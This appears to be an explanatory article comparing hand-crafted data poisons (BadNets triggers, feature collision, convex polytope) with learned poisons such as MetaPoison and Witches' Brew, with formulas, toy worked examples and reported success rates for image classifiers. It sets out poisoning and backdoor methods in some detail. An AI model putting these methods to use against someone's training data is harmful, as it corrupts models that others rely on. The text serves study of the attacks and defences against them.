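# Learned and hand-crafted data poisoning, and why learned poisons are hard to interpret

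## What separates a learned poison from a hand-crafted one?

Data poisoning means altering a machine-learning model's training data so that the model behaves as an attacker wants. The attacker does not need to alter the model directly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that wrote detection signatures for computer worms. Spam filters were another early target. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras et al., 2020), a survey of the field, describes how an attacker can fill spam with words from legitimate email, so that a filter trained on those messages starts to score legitimate email as spam.

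The spam attack is easy to understand because a person designed it. Learned poisons are found by a computer search. The attacker specifies the mistake the model should make after training, and the computer looks for small changes to the training data that produce it. Nobody decides how the changes should cause the mistake, and it is not clear that anyone can work it out afterwards.

### How altered examples change a model

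An image classifier is usually a neural network: a long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns the pixels of a picture into a score for each possible label. Training sets the weights. The training program takes a small batch of labelled pictures and measures, with a loss function, how wrong the network's answers are. It then computes the gradient of the loss, which shows for every weight how a small change would raise or lower the error, and moves all the weights a short way downhill:

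$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_{\theta}\,\mathcal{L}(\text{batch};\,\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss and $\alpha$ for the step size. The program repeats this thousands of times, using the next batch each time.

Each training step computes its gradient from a batch of pictures, so changing a picture changes every step that uses it. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) trained networks for 200 passes through the data, so each altered photograph could affect the weights 200 times. Each effect was small. On average, two training steps with the poisons in the batch did not change the answer that the attacker was targeting, but a full training run often did.

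Poisoning alters a model's weights, so the model can later get a picture wrong even if nobody has touched that picture. The better-known adversarial example is an input that an attacker modifies slightly after training to fool the finished model, without changing its weights.

### The attacker's aims and limits

A targeted poison changes the model's answer on one chosen input, the target, and leaves its other answers unchanged. In Huang and colleagues' introductory example, the attacker wants the model to classify a particular photograph of a parrot as "dog". The poisoned network still recognises an eagle, an owl and a lovebird, so a routine accuracy check doesn't reveal the attack. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour with a broader effect, since any picture that contains its trigger, such as a small patch, sets it off.

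Unlearnable examples have a cruder aim, which is to make models trained on them do badly on clean data. Usually all of the training data is perturbed. Security researchers classify them as availability attacks because they deny people a working model, though the person using them may simply be protecting property. Goldblum and colleagues describe a method that alters every image in a dataset, and suggest that a social media company could use it on its users' pictures to keep competitors from training on them.

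Most of the poisons discussed here are clean-label. NIST uses the term for attacks in which the attacker controls the training examples but not their labels. Huang and colleagues use it for poisoned images that look unmodified and correctly labelled. A typical clean-label poison, such as a photograph of a dog with faint noise added and the label "dog", meets both definitions and would pass a human check.

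The attacker has two limits. The perturbation limit, written $\epsilon$, is the most that any pixel may change. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and Huang and colleagues used a limit of 8 and also shifted the colours slightly. The poison budget is the share of the training set that the attacker may alter. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, where a budget of 1 per cent means 500 pictures. Any success rate should be reported with both limits, since an attack that needs a tenth of CIFAR-10 must alter 5,000 pictures, as many as a whole class contains.

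An attacker rarely has access to the victim model, the one that somebody will train on the poisoned data. The attacker therefore usually builds the poison on a substitute, called a surrogate model, and hopes it also works on the victim. Huang and colleagues showed that this can work by uploading poisoned data to Google's Cloud AutoML, which hides its network and training settings from users. With a budget of 0.5 per cent, their attack succeeded more than 15 per cent of the time.

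Whether the victim trains from scratch or fine-tunes also makes a large difference to an attacker. Training from scratch starts from random weights. Fine-tuning takes a network that has already learned from other data and adapts it to a new task, sometimes by adjusting only the last layer. Just before its last layer, a network represents each picture as a list of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, and its final answer depends only on that list. Researchers call the space of these lists feature space. Pictures that the network represents similarly lie close together in this space, even if they look different to a person. An attacker who faces fine-tuning can often obtain the starting network and inspect its feature space in advance, but when the victim trains from scratch, its feature space does not exist yet.

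In fine-tuning, Huang and colleagues reached 100 per cent success with about 25 poisons, or 0.05 per cent of the training data. When training from scratch, they needed to poison 1 per cent of the data to reach a success rate between 40 and 90 per cent, depending on the network and the pair of classes.

### Three ways to make a poison

Classifying a poison as hand-crafted if a person made it and learned if a computer did is nearly right, but it misclassifies one important family of attacks.

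A hand-crafted poison uses a pattern that a person designs. BadNets (2017), which NIST credits as the first backdoor poisoning attack, added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels to a chosen class. The network learned to associate the patch with that class, and then assigned any picture with the patch to it. People chose both the pattern and how it would work, so the attack needs no search.

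In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), Shafahi, Huang and colleagues decided how the poison would work, then used a program to compute pixels that no person could have drawn. Their "optimization-based" method uses feature collision, which gives a harmless-looking training image almost the same internal representation as the target so that the network treats the two alike. In one experiment, the program adjusted a picture of a frog over 12,000 rounds to bring it close to an aeroplane in feature space while keeping it looking like a frog.

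*MetaPoison* dropped that decision. Huang and colleagues had a program simulate short stretches of training, measure how far the network still was from giving the target the wrong label, and adjust the poison pixels to reduce that distance. This is a two-level problem, because the attacker chooses data to get a result that depends on a training run, which in turn depends on the data. An early draft of *MetaPoison*, submitted anonymously to a 2020 conference, puts the change more bluntly. It says that earlier attacks relied on assumptions about how a network would respond, either that its decision boundary would wrap around a nearby poison or that it would rely on a planted pattern. It says the new method needed no such assumption, because the optimisation would produce a mechanism implicitly.

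A poison is hand-crafted if its designer chose how it works, even if a computer tuned the pixels. The BadNets patch and the feature-collision frog are both hand-crafted in this sense. A learned poison is found by optimising the effect it has after training, without anyone specifying how it should work.

The quickest way to tell whether a poison is learned or hand-crafted is to look at what the attack's program minimises. Shafahi and colleagues minimised the distance between poison and target in feature space, plus a penalty for straying from the original picture, so their formula doesn't include the trained model's answer. Huang and colleagues minimised the target's loss after some training, with no term for feature space. An attacker can therefore redirect a learned poison by rewriting the goal. In their 2020 draft, Huang and colleagues altered pictures of one class, such as cars, so that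 a picture from another, such as a deer, would receive a label from a third, such as "horse". This worked nearly as well as the ordinary attack, and they pointed out that it should have been impossible if clean-label poisons worked only by feature collision.

Some surveys divide poisoning attacks differently. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, group feature collision with two-level methods, because both produce perturbations by solving an optimisation problem, and contrast them with backdoor triggers. This grouping suits their comparison of attacks by computation and stealth. They found that triggers take little computation to make but may be easier to detect than optimised perturbations, which take more. Goldblum and colleagues come closer to the distinction used here. They treat all data poisoning as a two-level problem in principle, and methods that do not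 tackle it directly as heuristic approaches to it.

Even among backdoors, the use of an optimiser does little to settle whether a poison is learned or hand-crafted, because a person may still have chosen the mechanism. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild et al., 2020) tests two backdoor attacks whose training images are made by optimisation and show no noticeable patch.

Some attacks are hard to classify. Witches' Brew, a 2020 method that Goldblum and colleagues describe, looks for poisons whose gradient points the same way as the gradient that would teach the network the wrong label for the target. Its designers chose what the poison should do to a training step, but not which pattern in the image should do it or where the poison should sit in feature space. It seems best to count Witches' Brew as learned, but the boundary depends on how much the designer leaves open. Other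 attacks mix the two approaches. Cinà and colleagues list a backdoor that uses an ordinary patch as its trigger at test time but finds the training images that plant it through a two-level search.

### What *MetaPoison* claimed

Huang and colleagues concluded that because their poisons were learned, the mechanisms by which they work, like adversarial examples, "likely do not lend themselves to an easy human interpretation". They added that this makes the poisons difficult to detect.

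The word "likely" marks the claim as a conjecture, and "easy" leaves room for an interpretation that takes hard work. The evidence for the claim is also narrow. It comes from a network fine-tuned on data that contained five poisons, and a plot of where the poisons and the target lay in feature space. Feature-collision poisons would have landed on top of the target, but these lay neither there nor among the other pictures of the target's class. The plot therefore rules out one known explanation, feature collision, for one successful attack, but it doesn't show that no other explanation exists. The paper also reports no experiment in which people studied the poisons and tried to say what the poisons would do.

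The paper that raised this question says in an appendix that the mechanism "remains elusive", but offers a partial explanation. It infers from further plots that the poisons take on features similar to the target's and so pull the target across the class boundary. These are internal features, which a person looking at the images would not see.

A poison that is hard to interpret is not necessarily hard to detect, because a pattern that means nothing to people could still leave a statistical trace that a program picks up. Huang and colleagues observed that some defences compare a training image with its neighbours in feature space, and that these defences might miss poisons that do not sit among the target's class. This is a reasonable worry, but it concerns the poisons' position in feature space, not whether people can interpret them.

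### What would count as understanding a poison

"Interpretation" is too vague to test, so it helps to replace it with three tasks that a person either can or cannot do: naming, prediction and rebuilding.

Naming means correctly identifying the pattern in the data that makes the attack succeed. An experimenter can check the person's answer by removing the pattern to see whether the attack fails, or by keeping only the pattern to see whether the attack still succeeds.

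Prediction means looking at the poisoned data and saying, before anyone trains on it, what the model will get wrong. For a targeted poison, the prediction should include which picture the model will mislabel, or at least what kind of picture, because the wrong label alone can be easy to guess. In the standard set-up, the attacker alters pictures from the class that the model is meant to mistake the target for. Someone who learns that the altered pictures are all dogs can therefore guess that the wrong label will be "dog" without understanding how the poison works.

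Rebuilding means using the explanation to make an equally effective poison by hand, under the same perturbation limit and budget, without searching for a poison that has the desired effect after training. This is the most demanding of the three, and probably the most informative, because people easily come up with plausible explanations for patterns that turn out to have no effect. If a learned poison succeeds in 70 per cent of attempts and the handmade copy in only 5 per cent, the explanation has left out most of what matters.

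The BadNets patch easily passes every test. A person can point to the patch, see that the pictures with it share a label, and draw another. A feature-collision poison does less well, even though it is hand-crafted. Shafahi and colleagues could say exactly how theirs was meant to work, and anyone with a copy of the network could check it by measuring distances in feature space. But they reported that their poisoned photographs were visually indistinguishable from the originals, so someone who had only the picture could not name a pattern or predict which image the poison targeted. A person can therefore know how a poison works without being able to recognize it in the pixels, and the claim that people cannot interpret learned poisons could mean that they lack either ability.

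### Gradients, features and human meaning

A poison can also be explained at different levels, and much of the apparent disagreement about whether anyone understands these attacks comes from confusing those levels.

The most basic explanation is by gradients. Write $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ for the attacker's loss, which is small when the network gives the target the label that the attacker wants. One training step on a batch with poisons in it moves the weights by $-\alpha\, g_{\text{train}}$, where $g_{\text{train}}$ is the gradient of the ordinary training loss. For a short step, the attacker's loss then changes as follows:

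$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta - \alpha\, g_{\text{train}}) \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta) - \alpha\, g_{\text{adv}} \cdot g_{\text{train}}$$

where $g_{\text{adv}}$ is the gradient of the attacker's loss. If the two gradients point in roughly the same direction, their product is positive, and a step that the victim takes for its own purposes also lowers the attacker's loss. Witches' Brew exploits precisely this. The explanation is correct, and it allows a computer to predict a good deal. It would also be just as correct for a BadNets patch, or for any other poison that works on a network trained by gradient steps, so it cannot tell anyone what is special about a particular set of altered dogs.

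An explanation by internal features describes where the poisons lie in the network's representation and how the target moves relative to them during training. Feature collision is one such explanation, and its designers had it before they built the attack. The *MetaPoison* appendix gives another, which came after the attack. Such explanations can distinguish one attack from another and suggest a defence, but they require access to a trained network and are stated in terms of positions and distances.

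An explanation by human meaning would say, for instance, that the poisoned dog pictures contain a faint wing shape or the texture of feathers. Only an explanation at this level lets a person pass the prediction test from the pictures alone. Such an explanation may not always exist. NIST gives as a possible reason for adversarial examples that models rely on non-robust features. These are patterns that help predict the label, but a small perturbation can reverse them and they do not match human perception. If learned poisons work through patterns like these, an explanation in terms of internal features could be accurate and complete without describing anything a person would recognise in a photograph of a dog.

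## How do hand-crafted poisons work, and why can people explain them?

The designer of a hand-crafted poison guesses how a network will respond to certain training data, then builds the poison based on that guess. If the attack works for the reason the designer had in mind, the guess also explains why it works. The patch trigger is based on a guess about what a network will learn, and feature collision is based on a guess about how a network already represents pictures.

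### A mark paired with a label

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a customer who pays someone else to train a network. The trainer is the attacker and controls the pictures, the labels and the training settings, which is far more than most poisoners control. The customer can check only the finished network's accuracy on pictures the trainer never saw.

Their first demonstration used MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The attacker copies some training images and brightens a single pixel, or a small pattern of pixels, in the bottom right corner of each copy. Gu and colleagues had checked that this corner is dark in every ordinary image, so no ordinary image contains the trigger. The attacker gives the marked copies a false label, such as "5" for every marked 1, adds them to the training set and trains the network. Unmarked 1s keep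 the label "1". Only the trigger distinguishes the two groups, so the network must use it to fit both, unless it memorises the images one by one.

Gu and colleagues tried all 90 combinations of a true and a false digit. In the worst case, the network failed to give the false label to 0.09 per cent of marked test images, and the error on clean images rose by no more than 0.17 percentage points. In a harder version, the network had to read every marked digit as the next digit up, which meant recognising both the digit and the mark. It succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time.

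They then moved to American traffic signs and used a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The network classified 90 per cent of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. When they stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network made the same mistake with 95 per cent confidence.

People can understand the rule "a yellow square on a stop sign means speed limit", and anyone can test it by adding or removing the square. Gu and colleagues also looked for evidence of it inside a network. In the last of the layers that extract visual features, they found three groups of neurons (units that each produce some of the network's internal numbers) that were active only when the trigger was present. They strengthened the connections into these neurons twentyfold, then retrained the network's final layers on clean Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user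 might. The attack became stronger, as expected if the neurons detect the trigger. Accuracy on marked Swedish signs fell to 45.1 per cent, compared with 61.6 per cent without the strengthening. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, from 74.9 to 68.3 per cent, so the neurons probably weren't quite as specialised as they looked.

### Two pictures in the same place

Feature collision is for an attacker who cannot change labels and cannot touch the target. Shafahi and colleagues computed the poison $p$ as the picture that minimises a sum of two terms:

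$$p = \arg\min_{x}\; \|f(x) - f(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|^2$$

Here $t$ is the target, $f$ gives a picture's position in feature space, and $\beta$ weights the second term. The base $b$ is an ordinary picture from the class that the attacker wants the model to put the target in. The program alternates between moving the poison picture towards the target in feature space and pulling its pixels back towards the base.

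Suppose the target is a fish and the base is a dog. The poison looks like a dog, so an honest labeller marks it "dog", but it sits among the fish in feature space. The victim retrains the last layer, which separates the classes with a flat boundary. Training moves this boundary to put the poison on the dog side. The target is not in the training set, so training does not correct the boundary if the target falls on the wrong side, and the target is so close to the poison that it tends to end up on the dog side too.

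A small example with invented coordinates shows the movement. It uses two dimensions, though real feature spaces have hundreds or thousands. The training set contains two dogs, at (0, 2) and (0, 4), and two fish, at (4, 0) and (4, 2). The straight line that leaves the widest gap between the classes is $x = 2$. The target, a fish at (3.2, 2.8), lies to the right of the line, so the classifier labels it correctly.

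The attacker adds one poison at (3, 3) with the label "dog". The old line would put this point on the fish side, so the line with the widest gap is now $x - y = 1$, which is turned 45 degrees from the old one. The value of $x - y$ is 0 or less for the three pictures labelled "dog" and 2 or more for the two fish, so the classifier fits all its training data. For the target, $x - y$ is 0.4, which is on the dog side. A typical new fish at (4, 1) has a value of 3 and keeps its correct label, which is why the attack barely affects overall accuracy.

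Shafahi and colleagues measured this turn in a real network. They took a network already trained on a large photograph collection and retrained only its last layer to tell dogs from fish. In 1,099 trials, each with a different target and a single poison, the attack succeeded every time. The boundary turned by 23 degrees on average, and accuracy on other pictures fell by about 0.2 percentage points. The conditions favoured the attacker, since the last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training pictures to fit, so it could fit any poison. Shafahi and colleagues warned that a 100 per cent success rate is not generally possible.

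### The watermark, and a wrong prediction

If the explanation is right, the poison and the target should coincide in a plot of the features before retraining, and the boundary should have turned afterwards. Shafahi and colleagues checked both predictions in an experiment where the victim fine-tuned every layer of a trained network. They used one poisoned image of a frog, with an image of an aeroplane as the target.

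The first prediction held, because the frog and the aeroplane lay on top of each other. The second failed, because the boundary hardly moved. Instead, the frog moved back among the other frogs, while the aeroplane stayed where it was. Retraining had corrected the flaws in the early layers that had made the frog resemble an aeroplane. In the invented example, this is like moving the poison from (3, 3) to (0, 3), between the two dogs. The best line is then $x = 2$ again, and the target is safe.

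Their remedy was to blend a faint copy of the target into each base picture before computing the poison:

$$b \leftarrow 0.3\,t + 0.7\,b$$

This watermark at 30 per cent opacity gives the poison visual overlap with the target, which retraining cannot easily remove. The attack also used about 50 poisons made from different base pictures, so that the network would have to find features separating the target from all of them at once. With 50 poisons, the network misclassified a bird as a dog in about 60 per cent of attempts. It misclassified aeroplanes as frogs 53 per cent of the time when they were chosen at random, and 70 per cent when the attacker picked those the network already classified with the least confidence. In a comparison on one aeroplane, leaving out the watermark, the variety of bases or the optimisation made the attack fail. Huang and colleagues later also found that the method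 fails without the watermark.

Even in the successful attacks, the boundary stayed almost still. The plots showed that as the network moved the poisons back to their own class, the target moved with them and crossed the boundary. Shafahi and colleagues concluded that the attack works by a different mechanism when all the layers can change. They had designed the attack to work by turning the boundary. Their prediction that it would turn was wrong in this case, but it was specific enough to check with a plot, and the same plot gave evidence of what was happening instead.

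The watermark also makes the poison easier for a person to understand. Shafahi and colleagues considered it hard to notice in small pictures at 30 per cent opacity but noticeable at 50 per cent. They admitted that some of the poisoned frogs did not look clean, but argued that a checker would probably miss the watermark without knowing the target or seeing all the poisons side by side. A checker who compared 50 poisoned dog pictures side by side might well spot the same faint bird in each one, and could then predict the attack from the pictures alone.

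### Surrounding the target instead of hitting it

Feature collision can also fail because two networks represent the same picture differently. A poison whose features match the target's in the attacker's surrogate may not match them in the victim. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) also noticed that the collision loss can leave obvious traces of the target in the poison, even without a watermark. When they made pictures of hooks collide with a picture of a fish, a fish's tail appeared in one hook picture and almost a whole fish in another. The loss only required hundreds or thousands of the network's internal numbers to match the fish's, and drawing a fish was apparently the easiest way to match so many.

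Their convex polytope attack asks for less. It places several poisons around the target in feature space, so that the target's features are a weighted average of theirs:

$$f(t) = \sum_{j} c_j\, f(p_j), \qquad c_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j c_j = 1$$

Zhu and colleagues proved that if this holds, every linear classifier that gives all the poisons one label must also give the target that label. This is because a straight line between any two points in the region a linear classifier assigns to a label stays inside that region. In the invented example, the attacker could replace the poison at (3, 3) with two at (2.4, 2) and (4, 3.6). Each is four times as far from the target as the old poison, but the target lies exactly halfway between them. Any line that puts both poisons on the dog side also puts the target there.

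Zhu and colleagues tested this with five poisons among 500 fine-tuning pictures, on victim models with only the last layer retrained. Feature collision never succeeded more than half the time against any of the eight network designs, while the polytope attack succeeded nearly half the time or more against most of them. Its poisons also showed almost no trace of the target. The polytope attack is therefore harder to recognise in the pixels than feature collision, but its explanation in feature space is more exact and is supported by a proof.

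The proof covers only the last layer. When the victim fine-tuned the whole network, the attack almost never worked, and its success rate was zero on one design that the attacker had used as a surrogate. Zhu and colleagues raised the success rate above 60 per cent on the surrogate designs by surrounding the target at several depths of the network at once. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) kept the geometric approach and reported a success rate about 50 per cent higher than that of the original polytope attack on some victims.

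### What the designer gives up

All of these collision methods need the feature extractor, the part of the network that computes $f$, to stay roughly as it was when the attacker made the poison. A victim who trains from scratch has no such extractor at the start. Huang and colleagues tried feature collision in this setting, using poisoned dog images to target bird images. It never succeeded at any poison budget, although their learned poisons often worked.

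This result comes from one pair of classes and does not always hold. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) put the collision loss into their own attack program, which also simulated the random cropping and flipping that victims apply to training pictures. With 1 per cent of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack succeeded 52.5 per cent of the time against a six-layer network trained from scratch, but only 1.25 per cent against an 18-layer one. They attributed the difference to depth. However, they let the attacker change pixel values by up to 32 against the shallow network and only 16 against the deep one, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of depth from that of the pixel limit.

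*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* tested attacks on models trained from scratch. At a limit of 8, the collision and polytope attacks had average success rates of 1.33 and 0.67 per cent. Two backdoor attacks that left the labels correct did little better, at 1.00 and 2.67 per cent. The paper warns that results for poisoning attacks depend heavily on the test set-up. The patch in *BadNets* needs no existing feature extractor, but its success depended on the attacker being able to write false labels.

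Another limit of feature collision is that it can only move the target into the poison's own class, because it works by making the network treat the target like the poison. A learned poison can give the target a third label.

### Knowing the plan without knowing the network

A designer can also be wrong about what the network will use. Zhu and colleagues drew a two-dimensional counterexample to feature collision, in which two poisons are the closest points to the target and the best linear classifier still labels the target correctly. The attack's success depends on where the poisons lie around the target as well as how near they are.

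It is also hard to predict without experiments whether a network will rely on a backdoor's planted pattern, as Huang and colleagues noted in their 2020 draft. A photograph of a dog already contains plenty of evidence for the label "dog", so the network may not rely much on a patch in the corner. False labels remove that evidence, which probably explains much of why the *BadNets* trigger works reliably.

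Even when the trigger works, the designer may not know how the network detects it. In the digit network, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters (small pattern detectors that slide across the image) that seemed to respond specifically to the bright pixels. They expected to find similar filters in the traffic-sign network but did not. They suggested that because the stickers appeared at many sizes and angles, the network might build its detector over several layers. They showed that the trigger activated particular neurons near the end of the network, but could only guess how the earlier layers recognised a yellow square.

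## How is a poison learned by optimising through training?

Patch triggers and feature collision can fail because their designers guess wrongly about what a network will use. An attacker could avoid guessing by altering some pictures, training a network on them, checking which label it gives the target, and trying again. Testing each change to each number this way is impractical, because a CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers and 500 poisons contain about 1.5 million. The attacker instead needs a gradient that shows, for all the pixels at once, how a small change would raise or lower the target's loss after training. Most research on learned poisons has focused on estimating that gradient.

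### Two losses, one inside the other

Huang and colleagues write the attacker's problem as two minimisations, one of which depends on the other:

$$X_p^* = \arg\min_{X_p}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\big(x_t, y_{\text{adv}};\, \theta^*(X_p)\big)$$

$$\theta^*(X_p) = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(X_c \cup X_p,\, Y;\, \theta\big)$$

Here $X_p$ stands for the poisons, $X_c$ for the clean pictures, $Y$ for the correct labels of both, $x_t$ for the target and $y_{\text{adv}}$ for the label the attacker wants the target to get. In the second line, the victim trains a model as usual, looking for the weights that best fit all the pictures. In the first line, the attacker looks for poisons, within the perturbation limit, that make the model with those weights mislabel the target.

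### A model with one weight

A model with a single weight is small enough to work through by hand. It multiplies its input $x$ by the weight $w$, and its loss is the squared difference between the output and the label. The weight is 0.8 and the learning rate, or step size, is 0.1. Suppose people would give the label 1 to any input between 0.5 and 2. The attacker controls one training example, which starts at $x = 1$ with the correct label 1. The attacker wants the model to output 0 for a target that is also at $x = 1$.

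If the attacker leaves the example alone, the model's output of 0.8 is too low, so a training step raises the weight:

$$w_{\text{new}} = 0.8 - 0.1 \times 2 \times 1 \times (0.8 - 1) = 0.84$$

The output for the target is now 0.84. The attacker's loss is the square of this number, 0.706.

Now suppose the attacker moves the example to $x = 1.5$. Its label is still correct, but the model's output for it is 1.2, which is too high, so the same training rule lowers the weight:

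$$w_{\text{new}} = 0.8 - 0.1 \times 2 \times 1.5 \times (1.2 - 1) = 0.74$$

The attacker's loss falls to 0.548. A correctly labelled point has moved the model the attacker's way.

The attacker can calculate this direction without trial and error. As a function of the poison $x$, the new weight is $0.8 - 0.2x(0.8x - 1)$, which has a slope of $-0.12$ at $x = 1$. The attacker's loss has a slope of 1.68 with respect to the weight. Multiplying the two slopes gives about $-0.20$, so raising the poison by 0.1 should lower the attacker's loss by about 0.02. This method is called unrolling, which means writing out one or more training steps as a single calculation and then computing how the loss at the end changes with the data at the start.

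This model is also simple enough that the two-level problem has an exact solution. If the victim trains on the poison until the loss reaches zero, the weight settles at $1/x$, and the attacker's loss is $1/x^2$. The best poison is therefore 2, the largest input that people would still label 1. At the starting point, the exact slope is $-2$, ten times as steep as the one-step estimate. The one-step estimate gets the direction right but badly underestimates how far the attacker's loss will eventually fall.

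### From support vector machines to neural networks

The first learned poisons targeted models where something close to this exact solution is possible. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, attacked classifiers that separate two classes with the widest possible gap. The boundary depends only on the training examples on the edge of the gap or on the wrong side of it. As long as this set of examples doesn't change, moving the poison slightly shifts the boundary smoothly, and a formula gives the direction that does the most damage. Biggio and colleagues moved the poison a little in that direction, updated the boundary and repeated.

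They tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, with 100 training images. The poison began as a copy of a digit from one class with the label of the other, such as a 7 labelled "1". In the runs they showed, a single optimised poison raised the error rate from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent, a much larger increase than the false label alone caused. Results averaged over many runs varied widely, which they attributed to the small datasets.

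The optimiser straightened the bottom of the 7 to look like a 1, made the lower part of a 9 rounder like an 8, and gave a 4 a ring of noise that resembled a 0. These poisons are learned, since Biggio and colleagues specified only that the classifier should make more errors, yet they are fairly easy to interpret, probably because the model is simple. For this linear classifier, the gradient is a weighted sum of real digit images, so each step adds or subtracts recognisable strokes. The attack also had no perturbation limit to keep the changes faint. Optimising a poison for its effect after training therefore does not by itself make it impossible to interpret.

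In 2017, Koh and Liang extended the approach to the last layer of a neural network with influence functions. These are a tool from statistics that estimates how a trained model would change if one of its training examples changed slightly, without training the model again. They rest on the fact that the gradient of the training loss is zero at a minimum. If a pixel changes, the weights must move to make the gradient zero again, and calculus gives the size of the movement. Applied to the attacker's loss, this gives

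$$\nabla_{X_p}\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = -\big(\nabla_{X_p}\nabla_{\theta}\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big)\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta}\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

The factor on the right is the effect of each weight on the target's loss, and the one in brackets describes how each pixel pushes on each weight. Between them is the inverse of $H$, the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that shows how the loss curves as the weights change. The inverse converts a push on the weights into how far they move before settling. In the one-weight model, the formula gives exactly $-2/x^3$, the slope of $1/x^2$.

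Koh and Liang attacked a network that distinguished dogs from fish. Its feature extractor was frozen, so the victim trained only the last layer. Huang and colleagues report that this targeted attack succeeded with one poison. The case is favourable for the formula because training only the last layer is usually a convex problem, meaning that all minima are equally good.

The formula is hard to apply to a whole deep network, whose training problem is not convex. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, point out that the memory needed for the Hessian grows with the square of the number of weights, and the time needed to invert it grows with the cube. For a network with 11 million weights, which is small by current standards, the Hessian would have about 121 trillion entries and fill some 480 terabytes.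 Some methods avoid storing the Hessian, but they still require training to reach a minimum with high precision, and deep networks are rarely trained that far. Even a perfect calculation would describe only one minimum, and the victim will probably reach a different one because the starting weights and the order of the batches are random.

Muñoz-González and colleagues traced the gradient through the training steps. Doing this directly would mean storing the weights after every step, so they used back-gradient optimisation, which starts from the final weights and runs training in reverse. At each step, the program reconstructs the previous weights and adds that step's contribution to the gradient. This works even if the victim's training doesn't reach a minimum, as long as the training steps are smooth and the program can undo them.

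Muñoz-González and colleagues traced between 60 and 200 training steps and allowed the attacker to use false labels. In tests on spam filters trained on 100 emails, an attacker who controlled 15 per cent of the training data raised the error rate to as much as 30 per cent for two linear classifiers and to 25 per cent for a small neural network. In a digit classifier, poisons making up less than 4 per cent of the data raised the error on 8s from about 20 to 50 per cent, and the classifier mistook most of the affected 8s for 3s. But Huang and colleagues report that the method did not work on deep networks, and that Muñoz-González and colleagues concluded that such networks were more resistant to poisoning than other models.

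### Looking two steps ahead

*MetaPoison* succeeded on deep networks by looking less far ahead. Huang and colleagues unrolled only two training steps, starting from the weights $\theta_0$ of a partly trained surrogate:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \alpha\, g(\theta_k, X_p), \qquad k = 0, 1$$

$$X_p \leftarrow X_p - \beta\,\nabla_{X_p}\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2)$$

The first line is a normal training step, applied twice, where $g$ is the gradient of the training loss on a mixture of clean and poisoned pictures. The second line computes the target's loss at the new weights, works backwards through both training steps to find how each pixel affects that loss, and changes the pixels by a small amount that depends on $\beta$. The program then brings any pixel that exceeds the perturbation limit back within it.

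Huang and colleagues gave several reasons why two training steps should be enough for the calculation, even though a victim in their experiments took about 80,000. They cited a proof that, under mild conditions, the error from cutting the calculation short shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, while rounding errors grow as the calculation gets longer. They also argued that an exact gradient for one long training run would fit the chance details of that run. When they varied the number of steps, one step gave clearly worse poisons, two to nine worked about equally well, and twelve did slightly better.

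The poisons stay in the victim's data throughout training, so they have to push the weights in a useful direction at every stage. Simulating two steps from a single set of weights covers only one stage. Huang and colleagues therefore used 24 surrogates at different stages, the first trained for one pass through the data, the second for two, and so on. For each update of the poisons, they simulated two training steps from every surrogate, averaged the 24 losses and traced the average back to the poisons' pixels. They then trained each surrogate for one more pass on clean data. Any surrogate that reached the end of the range restarted from new random weights. They updated the poisons 60 times in total.

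Making 500 poisons for CIFAR-10 took about six hours on a graphics processor. Huang and colleagues estimated that each poison took 5,760 forward and backward calculations, compared with 12,000 for feature collision. The 5,760 figure excludes the initial training of the surrogates.

### Why one surrogate is not enough

The one-weight model shows how a poison can overfit, meaning it works on the surrogate but fails on the victim. Suppose the attacker's only surrogate is at an early stage of training, with a weight of 0.3. The model's output for the unaltered example is far below the label, so a training step raises the weight to 0.44. If the attacker moves the example down to $x = 0.5$, the step raises the weight to only 0.385. The attacker's loss after one step falls from 0.194 to 0.148, so the change appears to help.

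But a victim who trains to the end on this poison reaches a weight of $1/0.5 = 2$. The output for the target is then 2, which is further from 0 than the 1 that the unaltered example would have produced. The poison helps the attack in the first steps of training but harms it over the whole run. If the attacker also has a surrogate at 0.8, the one-step slopes have opposite signs, about $+0.07$ at the early stage and $-0.20$ at the later one. Their average is negative, so the attacker correctly moves the poison up.

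Huang and colleagues found that, in real networks, poisons made with a single surrogate fitted that network's weights at one stage of training and did not steer new networks towards the attacker's label. Success rose as they added surrogates until there were about 24, then levelled off. Over 100 victim training runs, poisons succeeded 60 per cent of the time when the surrogates were restarted from new random weights and 51 per cent when they were not. Chance could account for part of this modest difference.

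### What the two-step attack could do in 2020

*MetaPoison*'s success rates of 100 per cent in fine-tuning and 40 to 90 per cent from scratch were striking for a clean-label attack in 2020. Each from-scratch rate covers ten targets, with six victim models trained per target, and an attack counted as a success only if the victim assigned the target the label the attacker had chosen. The rate of over 15 per cent on Google Cloud AutoML comes from only 20 models, so it represents a handful of successes.

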